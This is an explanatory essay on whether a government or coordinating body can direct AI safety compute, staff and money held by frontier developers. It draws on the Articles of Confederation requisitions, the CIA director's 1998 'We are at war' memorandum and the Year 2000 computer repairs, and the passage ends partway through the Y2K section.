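# Can a coordinating authority direct AI safety resources that separate organisations hold?

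## Who holds the resources and what a coordinating authority can do

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. It requires computing power, skilled people, money and access to the systems. The companies that build the systems hold most of these resources, and governments hold smaller amounts, spread across separate agencies. Anyone who wants more of the resources to go to safety has to get them from organisations that have other uses for them. The question is whether a government, or a body it sets up for the purpose, can do this, and what happens when it gives the order but cannot punish a refusal.

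A *coordinating authority* is a person or body whose job is to get several organisations to work towards one goal, whether or not it commands them. A *resource holder* is an organisation that owns or controls compute, staff or budget. The most important holders for AI are the *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. *AI safety resourcing* is the compute, staff time, money and model access that any holder gives to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.

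### Who holds the four resources

*Compute* is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, which developers use to train, run and test their models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, says that some safety research needs a lot of compute, either for experiments done in advance or for monitoring a model while it runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the usual unit) and Anthropic probably had more than a million. Epoch, a research institute that tracks the industry, derived the OpenAI figure from the electric power capacity of the company's data centres. As the title implies, frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

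Control of a resource can also be split between organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The cloud company owns the machines, and the developer decides what runs on them. The developer therefore decides whether the computing power goes to safety work, but a coordinating authority could seek leverage over either company.

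The same filing, a prospectus that Anthropic submitted in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gives the clearest spending figures. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. At most 27% of its compute spending in that half-year went to serving paying customers, according to the economist Li Gan in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The rest paid for research, model development, internal use and free users. For OpenAI, Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

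The most direct figure for the safety share comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also warned that the share of compute does not measure the whole safety effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that caveat in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Gan points out that the labels behind the 6% were best-effort and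 covered a single week.

Still, the number allows a rough estimate. If the July week was typical of the preceding half-year, and all the compute that did not serve paying customers went to research, Anthropic would have spent about $390 million on safety compute in six months. Both assumptions are crude, and the second overstates the total. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (formerly the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), had $10 million for all of fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

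Staff are harder to count. In her opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), Parmy Olson suggested that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but she called the underlying estimate rough. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies into compute, staff and other costs, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of developers' publications into safety and other work. This measures what companies choose to publish, and they publish in places that are not equivalent, such as paper indexes and their own front pages.

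A university can rent chips and hire researchers, but only the developer of an unreleased model can let those researchers examine it, study its internal workings or retrain it to see what it can do. A coordinating authority would also depend on the developer for this access, even if it had plenty of money.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

The best-known figure for what AI developers should spend on safety comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to the funding for capabilities. As evidence that safety is neglected, they gave an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern it. They wanted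 the money to cover work such as making models robust in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, testing for dangerous capabilities, and building defences against misuse of other people's AI.

Anthropic's 6% and the 33% measure different things, so they don't show that the company falls short by a factor of five. The 6% is a share of research compute in one week, under a labelling rule that counts mixed work as capability work. The 33% is a share of a whole research budget, including salaries. If safety researchers use less compute per head than their colleagues, their share of the budget is larger than their share of compute. It would have to be much larger to reach a third, though, and I know of no evidence for that in the company's figures.

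Since 2023 the idea has been proposed again, this time as a rule. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require AI companies to devote some percentage of their compute to outside customers and some percentage to safety research, ideally research that others can inspect, and leave them the rest for capabilities. Gan observes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets aside no compute for safety research. Any minimum would also face the labelling problem. Under Anthropic's rule, work that serves safety and capabilities equally counts as capability research. A developer that had to meet a quota would have an incentive to adopt the opposite rule, which could raise its reported safety share without changing how it uses its compute.

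### What an authority can use

Bengio and colleagues had no power over anyone's budget, so their proposal was a request, the weakest way to direct resources. A company that agrees to a request usually makes a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise it can break without legal penalty. A *directive* is an instruction that may or may not carry a penalty for ignoring it, and readers can't tell from its firm wording whether it does.

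Budget review happens before the holder receives the money. Government agencies are funded by *appropriations*, money that a legislature grants to a named agency for a stated purpose. A coordinator may have the right to examine an agency's draft budget and issue a *budget certification*, a formal finding on whether the draft is adequate for a shared goal. This can influence public agencies but not private developers, whose money comes from customers and investors.

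An authority can also pay the organisations that hold the resources. Bengio and colleagues mention research grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that nobody has made yet. The authority doesn't need the power to punish holders, but it does need funds on the scale of their own. A body with CAISSI's budget could not pay enough to get much of a frontier developer's attention.

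An authority that controls a scarce input has leverage over organisations it neither owns nor funds. A *priority order* obliges a company to fill one customer's order before others. An *allocation* is a government decision on how much of a scarce material, service or facility each user receives. In AI, chips are an obvious candidate for such an input, since a single foundry in Taiwan makes the chips that provide almost all of the compute behind leading models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That foundry, however, is outside US and UK territory.

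The law can also give an authority *enforcement power*, which is the ability to penalise a holder that does not comply, for example by fining it, withholding its budget or blocking a sale. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary. They also wanted regulators to require developers to give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development, so that access would no longer be voluntary.

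None of these means amounts to control. An authority *directs* an organisation when it tells the organisation what to do with its resources, and *controls* it when the authority can move the resources itself. Suppose an organisation is told to run safety experiments in a data centre and does nothing. If a government owns the data centre, its own staff can schedule the experiments anyway. If a developer runs the data centre, the experiments can't go ahead until the developer agrees, and the government can only penalise the delay, even if it has a legal right to give orders.

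### When a holder complies

A simple condition describes the choice. Let $b$ be the holder's own benefit from complying, $c$ the cost, $F$ the penalty for refusing and $p$ the probability that the authority detects the refusal. The holder complies when

$$b + pF > c.$$

In a hypothetical case with made-up numbers, an authority tells a developer to move compute worth $400 million a year from capability research to safety research. The developer expects the move to bring it $250 million in benefits, from fewer accidents and more trusting customers. With no penalty, it keeps the compute where it is, because the benefits fall $150 million short of what the compute is worth. The authority then announces a $500 million fine for not complying. If the developer puts the chance of detection at 20%, the expected fine is $100 million, which is too little to close the gap. At 40%, the expected fine is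 $200 million, and the developer complies. The break-even chance is 30%, which is the $150 million gap divided by the $500 million fine.

An authority has alternatives to a fine. A payment of more than $150 million would have the same effect. A rule that also binds the developer's rivals might too, since part of the $400 million is what the developer would lose by falling behind them. If the developer came to believe that its own benefit exceeded $400 million, a request would be enough.

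Two of these quantities, detection and cost, are hard to estimate for AI. An outside observer can count chips, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users with it, but Gan stresses that telling safety research from capability research is harder. The developer may not track the difference either. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". As for cost, Gan infers from the prospectus that Anthropic could sell more computing capacity to customers than it does, and keeps it for research because it values research more. If he is right, the market price of the compute understates what the company would lose by giving it up.

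The condition also leaves out several complications. An authority that detects a breach may lack the will or the votes to punish it, so $p$ has to cover every step from detecting the breach to collecting the fine. The condition holds only if the holder knows the order is meant for it and is able to comply, and no fine will produce experienced safety researchers where there are none to hire. Finally, it allows only for full compliance or none, while real organisations often comply partially and late.

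### Congress under the Articles of Confederation

The early United States was close to a pure test of $F = 0$. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, in force from March 1781, Congress could not tax. It estimated the men, money and supplies needed for the common cause, divided the total among the states according to their economic strength, and sent each state a demand called a requisition. The states had a constitutional duty to comply, but Congress could not force them to. It also could not bypass them, because its acts did not apply directly to individual citizens, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* explains.

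Even before the Articles were in force, the states failed to deliver the food that Congress had requisitioned in February 1780, and some in Congress then sought a power to coerce them (*Coercive Powers Amendment*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2015). George Washington complained that one state would comply with a request, another would neglect to, and a third would carry it out "by halves", so that "we are always working up hill". The states were fighting a war that they could lose, which suggests that a strong common interest was not enough to make them comply.

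The states shared that interest, but each could benefit without paying, because an army that defends thirteen states also defends the ones that have not paid for it. Edmund Randolph of Virginia said that every state used the probable default of the others as a pretext for its own, in a remark quoted in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009). Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that some states had done nothing since the end of the war, and that others had paid at first but stopped when they saw that they were carrying the whole burden. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty 2009) opens with the passage. Washington, Randolph and Ellsworth all favoured a stronger national government, so they had a motive to exaggerate the system's failings, and their remarks don't show what fraction of the money arrived. But they agree on the mechanism, and it is not limited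 to the eighteenth century. On the commentator Zvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators by itself but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

Inability to pay may explain some of the money the states left unpaid, but on Cain and Dougherty's (1999) analysis, the incentive to hold back explains more. Their paper, *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, examines the armed rising of indebted Massachusetts farmers in 1786 and 1787, when the common need was plain, and concludes that the states had sufficient resources to fund a national army. The requisitions were nevertheless heavy. According to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787*, a textbook account, Congress asked for $3 million in 1785, four times the previous year's levy, and 30% of that had to go to foreign lenders who insisted on gold or silver.

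Congress tried to get an income of its own. In February 1781 it asked the states for power to collect import duties, but the request failed in December 1782. The following March, a committee that included Alexander Hamilton and James Madison proposed a 5% duty, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), and Congress sent the states a new request in April 1783. By 1785 it still had no such duty and had gone back to requisitions. The Articles required every state to consent to an amendment, so Congress could not stop depending on the states for money unless they all agreed.

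Hamilton drew the general lesson in *Federalist* No. 15, one of the newspaper essays of 1787 and 1788 that argued for the new Constitution. He wrote that a law must carry a penalty for disobedience, and that without one, a command presented as a law is only advice or a recommendation. In the terms of the condition above, Congress could see who had not paid, so $p$ was close to one, but this made no difference because $F$ was zero. The argument goes too far as a universal rule, because a holder that gains more from complying than it gives up will comply without any threat. It applies when the holder alone gives something up but shares the benefit with others.

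He added that a government can enforce a law against individuals through the courts, but against a state only by force of arms. The Constitution accordingly let Congress tax people directly instead of billing their states. This distinction limits the comparison, because a frontier developer is in this respect much more like a citizen than a state. A court can fine it without military force, provided that a legislature has first passed a law for the court to apply.

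## The CIA director's "We are at war" directive of 1998

American intelligence agencies only partly followed their coordinator's orders before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they shared a president, a legislature and a treasury. A coordinator might expect such agencies to follow an order more readily than the states that ignored Congress's requisitions, which were almost sovereign.

Until Congress replaced the post in 2004, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and was the nominal head of the intelligence community, the US agencies that collect and analyse secret information. The other agencies included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and an agency for satellite imagery, both part of the Department of Defense. George Tenet became DCI in 1997. In August 1998 al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist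 organisation, bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Four months later Tenet tried to mobilise the CIA and the other agencies against al-Qaeda.

### The memorandum and its readers

On 4 December 1998 Tenet declared in a memorandum that "We are at war" and wrote that he wanted "no resources or people spared in this effort", whether inside the CIA or in the wider intelligence community. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, quotes the memorandum. The quoted wording does not specify how many analysts to move, which programme should lose them, or by when.

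Tenet did give two people specific tasks. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005), he told his deputy director to chair an interagency group that would write an integrated plan against bin Laden. Charles Allen, the assistant director for collection, coordinated how the agencies gathered raw intelligence from satellites, intercepts and informants. Tenet told him to call a meeting of the NSA, the imagery agency and others immediately, and to make sure they were doing everything possible for the Counterterrorist Center, the CIA unit that ran operations against terrorists. Tenet (2005) quoted this passage in a rebuttal to the Inspector General and called Allen's task the most important in the memorandum.

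Only a handful of people received the memorandum. Tenet addressed it to several CIA officials and to Joan Dempsey, his deputy for community management, who removed the sections on covert action and faxed the rest to the heads of the major intelligence agencies. Almost all the officials whom the 9/11 Commission's staff interviewed had never seen it or had learned of it only after the attacks, according to the staff statement in the public hearing transcript *Law Enforcement and the Intelligence Community* (2004).

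Officials who knew of the memorandum disagreed about whom it was for. Lieutenant General Kenneth Minihan, then the director of the NSA, believed that it applied only to the CIA, because nobody had told him of any shortcomings at the NSA. CIA officials thought that Tenet meant the rest of the community, because they believed that they were already doing all they could and that the other agencies needed to do their share. Both sides seem to have assumed that an order to do more was meant for whoever had been doing too little, and neither thought that this described them.

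The 9/11 Commission concluded that the memorandum had "little overall effect" on mobilising either the CIA or the community.

### What the director could do about a refusal

The Commission wrote that the DCI had "to direct agencies without controlling them". The main reason was that Congress did not give him the appropriations for the other agencies' work. The Los Angeles Times' *9/11 Panel Finds CIA Slow to See Looming Threat From Al Qaeda* explained that he had little leverage over them because they got their funding and much of their direction from the Department of Defense. An agency head could therefore ignore Tenet's memorandum without putting the agency's next budget at risk.

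The DCI also knew little about what the agencies did with their money. The CIA had an accounting system and a comptroller for its own operations, but the 9/11 Commission staff found that the community as a whole had neither. To track the community's spending, the DCI relied on the agencies' separate financial systems, which had no standard definitions of expenditure. An aide who wanted to know whether the community was spending more on al-Qaeda after December 1998 could not simply add up the agencies' figures. In the condition $b + pF > c$, both the penalty for refusing ($F$) and the probability of detection ($p$) were low.

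Congress had tried to strengthen the office in 1996 by creating the post that Dempsey held and three assistant directors, for collection, for analysis and production, and for administration. Their authority was limited, and the Commission judged that the vision of central management "clearly has not been realized".

Still, the DCI had some power to move money and staff from one agency to another. Tenet said that to make a transfer once the budget year had begun, he needed the agreement of the directors of the agencies that held the money, the Secretary of Defense, the head of the White House budget office and six committees of Congress. This took months, and he could never count on getting approval in time.

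Tenet also did not set the nation's intelligence priorities. President Clinton had ranked them in a directive known as PDD 35, and Tenet argued that he could issue guidance within that ranking but not overrule it. The CIA Office of Inspector General faulted him for not working with the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, to raise the rank of counterterrorism. Tenet answered that the council had shown no interest in reopening PDD 35.

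### Why the order had so little effect

A joint inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees charged that Tenet had been "either unwilling or unable" to marshal the community's resources. New legal powers would help a director who was unable to do so, but would do little if he was unwilling. Four more specific explanations are possible: he lacked power over the budgets, his readers did not know whom he meant, he had no costed plan, and nobody followed up on the order.

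The Inspector General's team found that the CIA, which Tenet ran, moved no resources from other programmes to counterterrorism during the budget year, even after his memorandum. His lack of control over other agencies' money therefore does not seem to have been his main problem. Between fiscal 1997 and September 2001, CIA managers instead took money from the base budgets of the Counterterrorist Center and other counterterrorism programmes to meet other needs. (The CIA redacted the amount before releasing the report.) Some of the money strengthened the infrastructure of the clandestine service, which helped counterterrorism indirectly. The rest paid for general levies, which the agency called corporate "taxes", and for purposes unrelated to terrorism.

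Tenet had not used all his powers over the other agencies either. In the five years before the attacks, he used his authority six times to move funds from them to the CIA. One transfer helped to pay for a Middle East programme related to terrorism, but none supported a programme against bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and he never used his authority to move staff into those programmes. The six transfers are evidence that the procedure could work, although it was slow.

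Tenet did not deny that he had avoided such transfers, and he gave reasons. During the 1990s the intelligence community had lost a quarter of its people and nearly $30 billion in investment compared with the 1990 level, and he thought it had to rebuild as a whole. The Counterterrorist Center needed more intercepts and satellite images, so taking money from the agencies that supplied them would have hurt the Center too. Where he could, he shifted resources in future budgets rather than in the current year's. Over the decade, he wrote, national intelligence funding for counterterrorism tripled while the total intelligence budget fell by 10% after inflation. The CIA's own counterterrorism resources nearly quadrupled, and by August 2001 it had the equivalent of 700 officers working on counterterrorism.

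For fiscal 1999, the CIA director went around the administration and worked with Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House, to obtain $1.2 billion in extra funds, only part of which was specifically for counterterrorism. Senior officials criticised him for it. On 5 November 1998, a month before the memorandum, he wrote to the president that the intelligence budget needed a large permanent increase. In a second letter the next year, he sought 6% more than the projected budgets for 2001 to 2005. The White House budget office approved only part of what he requested in the two letters.

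These figures are good evidence against the charge that Tenet neglected terrorism, but weaker evidence of what the memorandum achieved. The decade of growth began before the memorandum was issued in December 1998 and could have continued without it. The Inspector General attributed the CIA's increase between 1998 and 2001 to supplemental appropriations, extra money that Congress grants outside the regular budget. A coordinator can direct new money to a new purpose without shrinking any existing programme. Tenet asked for something harder in the memorandum, since "no resources spared" implies that other work should give way. He did cite one case of reallocating funds within the existing budget, but he dated it to 1997.

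His argument about intercepts and images is persuasive where it applies. A coordinator can damage the goal by taking resources from an organisation that the goal depends on, and an outsider may not see that dependence. But managers inside the CIA took money from counterterrorism after their director had told them to spare nothing, so his lack of power over other agencies' budgets accounts for only part of the failure.

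The Center was short of experienced staff as well as money. Its managers did not spend all of their base budget, even after others had reduced it. The Center's bin Laden unit was overworked, and most of its officers lacked the experience and training for the job. In 2001 the Center won permission to add about ten analysts for long-term assessments, which officials saw as a major bureaucratic victory. It then struggled to find them, and the head of the new branch started work on 10 September 2001.

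**The addressee.** A better distribution list alone would not have been enough to prevent misreadings like Minihan's, because the CIA officials were among the addressees and still thought the order was for somebody else. They needed to know what they themselves had to give up.

In his second reply to the Inspector General, *Response to Inspector General's 9/11 Accountability Final Draft Report*, Tenet (2005) called it "nonsense" to suggest that agency heads were not fully aware of the priority because some did not recall receiving the memorandum. They had testified beside him at the annual budget hearings and heard him set out his priorities. He may well be right about what they knew in general, but Minihan's account concerns the narrower question of whether this order required the NSA to do anything new. If the agency heads did understand that Tenet wanted more from them, their freedom to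 carry on as before explains more of the outcome, and the choice of addressee explains less.

Tenet's deputy was to lead a group that should have turned the order into specific demands. The deputy chaired at least one meeting, but the discussions soon turned to day-to-day operations and the CIA's executive director took over as chair. Few if any officers from other agencies attended after that. Senior officers told the CIA Office of Inspector General that the intelligence community never produced a comprehensive strategic plan against bin Laden, either in response to the order or at any other time before the attacks.

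Tenet rejected this finding more strongly than any other. At the 2004 hearing he called the claim that he had no strategic plan "flat wrong", and he used the same words in a public statement when the CIA released the Inspector General's summary (NPR, 2007). He pointed to a 1999 CIA document called "The Plan", which covered intelligence collection and operations against bin Laden in Afghanistan and other refuges. He listed the officials briefed on it, who included people from the FBI and the National Security Council and the army's vice chief of staff. He told the Inspector General that the plan grew out of his memorandum.

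The two sides partly mean different things by a plan. The 9/11 Commission staff knew of The Plan and credited it with energising the recruitment of agents, but described it as essentially a CIA plan, not one for the whole community. They found no management strategy that listed the capabilities the community needed, from language training to analysts, and then the spending and organisational changes required to get them. Without one, even an excellent operational plan can leave the director of the NSA unsure how much of his budget should go towards it.

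Tenet and his head of operations told the Commission that they had a management strategy, which was to rebuild the CIA, on the theory that a stronger agency would be better at everything, including counterterrorism. Some officials saw a drawback, because an agency that tries to restore everything at once may not give its most urgent work the most support. Tenet was also using the political appeal of fighting terrorism to seek money for the whole agency, when members of Congress might have been more generous towards a convincing budget for counterterrorism alone. The strategy also did little for other agencies, since it mainly concerned the CIA.

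The lack of a costed plan is the explanation that best fits the evidence, although it is connected to the others. Without common accounts, Tenet's staff could hardly work out what the intelligence community was already spending on terrorism, let alone what it should add. But they had full accounts for the CIA. A plan could have set an amount for each CIA programme, and managers who moved money out of the Counterterrorist Center would have had to justify departing from it.

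The same director issued the memorandum's two assignments on the same day, which makes their outcomes useful to compare. The planning group faded, but the Inspector General, who was otherwise very critical, called Allen's work the most effective interagency effort against bin Laden. Allen set up a cell focused on al-Qaeda that often met daily and brought together analysts, CIA operations officers, and staff from the imagery agency and the NSA. The imagery agency gave al-Qaeda targets its highest priority in the daily competition for satellite time. In 2000 Allen worked with military officers on new ways to collect intelligence, and the Predator drone made its first flights over Afghanistan that September.

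Tenet wrote that Allen used his memorandum "as leverage in bringing the collectors together", reported to him directly and attended his regular meetings on bin Laden. The memorandum's effect is hard to isolate because the Inspector General traced Allen's effort to early 1998, long before Tenet issued it. Tenet himself acknowledged that Allen's December 1998 reply described extraordinary steps the agencies had already taken since the embassy bombings, though he insisted that this was only the start. He also complained that the Inspector General's team had never interviewed Allen, which, if true, is a serious gap in a report that judges how much Tenet contributed to Allen's work.

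The comparison is at least consistent with the view that regular attention from the director kept work on a task going. It doesn't prove this, because Allen was also asking for less. An agency can point a satellite at a different target tomorrow and point it back next week, and the satellite stays in its budget. The planning group would have had to ask the agencies for lasting commitments of people and money. Even Allen's success was limited. The Commission's staff found no comprehensive strategy that combined informants, images, intercepts and public sources.

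The two accounts of Tenet's role differ widely on a quarrel between the CIA and the NSA over their authorities. The quarrel remained unresolved well into 2001, and senior officers told the Inspector General's team that only Tenet's vigorous personal involvement could have settled it in time. On one disputed matter, Tenet replied that the criticism implied he should have "commanded a result". He did not work that way with Michael Hayden, Minihan's successor at the NSA, and he lacked the power to do so. In the end, he wrote, the president had to clarify the matter. Parts of the dispute are still secret, so an outsider can't tell how much a more forceful director could have achieved.

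Tenet's best evidence that hindsight coloured the whole report is an earlier inspection by the same office. In August 2001, weeks before the attacks, the Inspector General wrote that the Counterterrorist Center was fulfilling its responsibilities to other agencies and that its relations with the NSA had improved dramatically. The Center's staff had grown by 74% in five years and its budget had more than doubled. The inspectors did not ask Tenet to take any action. Four years later the office found that he had failed to use the Center effectively as a strategic coordinator. Tenet also noted that the later report never stated what level of resources would have been sufficient, and the team had in fact declined to judge this. His objection weakens the verdicts about adequacy, but it has much less force against the findings about transfers, because those are counts and Tenet mostly explained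 them without contesting them.

The Inspector General recommended that a board of outsiders review the performance of Tenet and other managers, including those who had moved money out of counterterrorism. Porter Goss, who led the CIA after Tenet, rejected the idea, according to The New York Sun's *Goss Rejected Plan To Evaluate Tenet's Performance*. The managers who moved the money had faced no penalty at the time, and Goss's decision spared them a formal review.

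All four explanations raise the question of how far the agencies shared Tenet's goal. Before 9/11, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The 9/11 Commission found that senior officials were uncertain whether bin Laden posed a radically new danger or a nastier version of a familiar one. A week before 9/11, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, was still asking in a memo whether the government was serious about the threat. An agency head who thought of al-Qaeda as one danger among many had a reasonable motive to keep his people where they were. The Commission believed that a formal assessment by the whole intelligence community could have forced the disagreement into the open, but the last one on terrorism dated from 1997. Tenet thought another would have added little, because the president and his senior advisers had lived through al-Qaeda's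 attacks and read about the threat daily. That may be true of the people at the top, but people further down controlled the resources, and many of them had seen much less.

### The millennium alert of December 1999

According to the Commission, the last weeks of 1999, a year after the memorandum, were the only time the whole government appeared to work together against terrorism. The FBI, which at other times shared almost no information, shared a great deal. Local police departments and airport managers received intelligence of a kind they had never seen before. Senior officials and the leaders of both houses of Congress gave the threat frequent attention.

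Tenet's formal powers were the same as in December 1998, so they can't account for the difference. The Commission pointed first to the public mood. People were already on edge about the new year and the computer failures it might bring. Then authorities in Jordan arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings there, and soon afterwards a US customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, apparently to attack Los Angeles airport. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week. Worried citizens flooded FBI field offices with calls, and reporters questioned police and airport officials wherever they appeared.

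The Commission considered shared information at least as important as the earlier anxiety about computers. Everyone now knew that the authorities had caught a terrorist in the United States, whereas before they had known only of an abstract threat. Publicity also gave each agency its own reason to act, since none would have wanted to explain after an attack why it had ignored a danger reported on the evening news. In the condition's notation, the agencies' own benefit from complying, $b$, rose sharply while the formal penalty stayed the same.

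Tenet claimed more of the credit for the intelligence agencies. He wrote that he had raised a full alert in December 1999, mainly because of reports from human sources, and that the alert led to the government's largest campaign of captures until then, with the CIA, the FBI and foreign services working together. The two accounts are compatible, because his alert may have started the operations abroad and the publicity may have brought in the police, the airports and the public at home.

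Cooperation also required less of the agencies than what Tenet had asked for a year earlier. Officials worked long hours and passed on reports for a few weeks, and no agency had to give up a programme. Even so, the effort wore people out and did not prevent a serious lapse. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, from a meeting in Malaysia but lost them in Bangkok. Nobody alerted the FBI or the immigration service to look for them, and they landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. The head of the CIA's al-Qaeda unit later acknowledged that his overworked staff might have suffered a letdown after the tension of the alert.

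The mobilisation did not produce lasting resources. Samuel Berger, the president's national security adviser, ordered a review of the government's defences against terrorism. According to Tenet, the participants proposed substantial increases in funding, but none came. The president and his advisers also paid considerable attention to border security but could not significantly improve it before they left office. Counterterrorism again became the work of a few specialised groups.

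In the summer of 2001, Tenet, the Counterterrorist Center and Clarke's interagency group again did all they could to raise the alarm about intelligence that al-Qaeda was planning something big. The warnings were mostly secret, and newspapers and television carried very little between May and September to add to public concern. FBI field offices apparently saw no unusual terrorist activity, and FBI headquarters did not push them to look harder.

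## The Year 2000 computer repairs, coordinated without enforcement powers

Ten months before Tenet wrote his memorandum, President Clinton appointed another coordinator with wide duties and few powers, and this one largely succeeded. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so from 1 January 2000 many computers would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop working. This fault, known as the Year 2000 or Y2K problem, affected banks, power companies, airlines and every federal agency, and each had to repair its own systems. On 4 February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion to make sure they completed the repairs.

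Its chair, John Koskinen, had recently been deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. He had no power to order a company to spend money. His authority over federal agencies came from the president's executive order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998), which instructed agency heads to give the problem their highest priority, lend the chair staff on request, and send the Council a representative who could commit agency resources. The order set no penalty for an agency that fell behind, but an agency head who ignored it was ignoring the president, so Koskinen had a standing with agencies that he lacked outside government.

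Some observers doubted that this was enough. The economist Edward Yardeni headed one section of *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) "Clinton's New Council Too Weak". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, praised the appointment but warned that the Council would be effective only if it used its influence on agencies, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998).

### Pressure on federal agencies

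OMB began collecting quarterly progress reports from the large agencies in May 1997, nine months before the Council existed. It sorted the agencies into three tiers and later made the slowest agencies report every month. In July 1998 the bottom tier held six agencies, including the Department of Defense and the Department of Transportation. That month, in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998), Koskinen said he would attend the monthly senior management meetings of all six. He did not claim to bring "great new insights", but his attendance meant that the agencies' leaders had to discuss their progress in front of somebody who reported to the president.

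A House subcommittee held its first hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and then issued public report cards grading the agencies' progress. The Department of Energy found that the cards got senior managers' attention and motivated them, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the whole effort.

Agencies postponed other work to make room for the repairs. The tax service persuaded Congress to delay parts of a reform law that would have required a lot of programming. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, put off changes required by a budget law, and the Federal Aviation Administration delayed upgrades to its own systems. Koskinen said setting such priorities was critical. His request was easier to act on than Tenet's "no resources spared", because a manager could see which jobs competed with the repairs for the same programmers.

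The repairs also needed new money, which Koskinen did not control. In October 1998 Congress appropriated $3.35 billion in emergency funds, $1.1 billion of it for the Department of Defense. Agencies applied to OMB, and Congress then had 15 days to consider the proposed spending. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some critical systems without this money and the ability to reallocate its own funds. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that OMB had released half of the civilian share within two months, perhaps without enough scrutiny. The committee thought the Council might have judged the requests better, but House proposals to give the Council more authority had not advanced.

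Koskinen estimated the federal cost at $5 billion in July 1998, and OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999) put it at $8.38 billion by December 1999. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion in total, a figure that the Senate Special Committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) also used. On these estimates, more than nine tenths of the money came from outside the federal government.

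In May 1997, 21% of critical federal systems were ready. OMB's *9th Quarterly Report* (1999) records a rise from 79% in February 1999 to 93% that May. In December, 99.9% were ready and only 8 of 6,175 systems remained unfinished. Eleven of the 24 large agencies missed the government's March 1999 deadline, and OMB then required monthly reports on every unfinished system.

These percentages rest on the agencies' own reports, and the agencies had identified which of their systems were critical. An agency could have raised its percentage by dropping a difficult system from the list. But the total number of listed systems hardly changed between May and December 1999, so this can't explain much of the late progress. Inaccurate reporting was a more serious problem. The Senate Special Committee reported in February 1999 that GAO had found instances where parts of the Department of Defense inaccurately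 reported whether their systems were ready. The department's inspector general and the armed services' internal auditors eventually issued more than 200 reports on the repairs, and GAO wrote that the department called auditing a major factor in its success.

### Companies, states and the law on sharing information

Outside the federal government, Koskinen relied on trade associations. The Council set up more than 25 working groups, each led by a federal agency, for sectors such as electricity, finance and food supply. Together the groups formed partnerships with more than 250 organisations. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalled that many associations were reluctant at first because they were used to lobbying and had never organised operations. He had to assure them that the government wanted to help them, not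 tell them what to do.

Companies' lawyers warned them that exchanging information about the fault with competitors might breach antitrust law, and that they could be sued if something they said about their products turned out to be wrong. In 1998 the Justice Department stated that sharing information with competitors to solve the problem did not in itself raise an antitrust issue. That October the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act limited companies' liability for statements they made in good faith. Several large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones. Electricity companies held regional conferences on testing and on faults in embedded chips, the small processors built into equipment.

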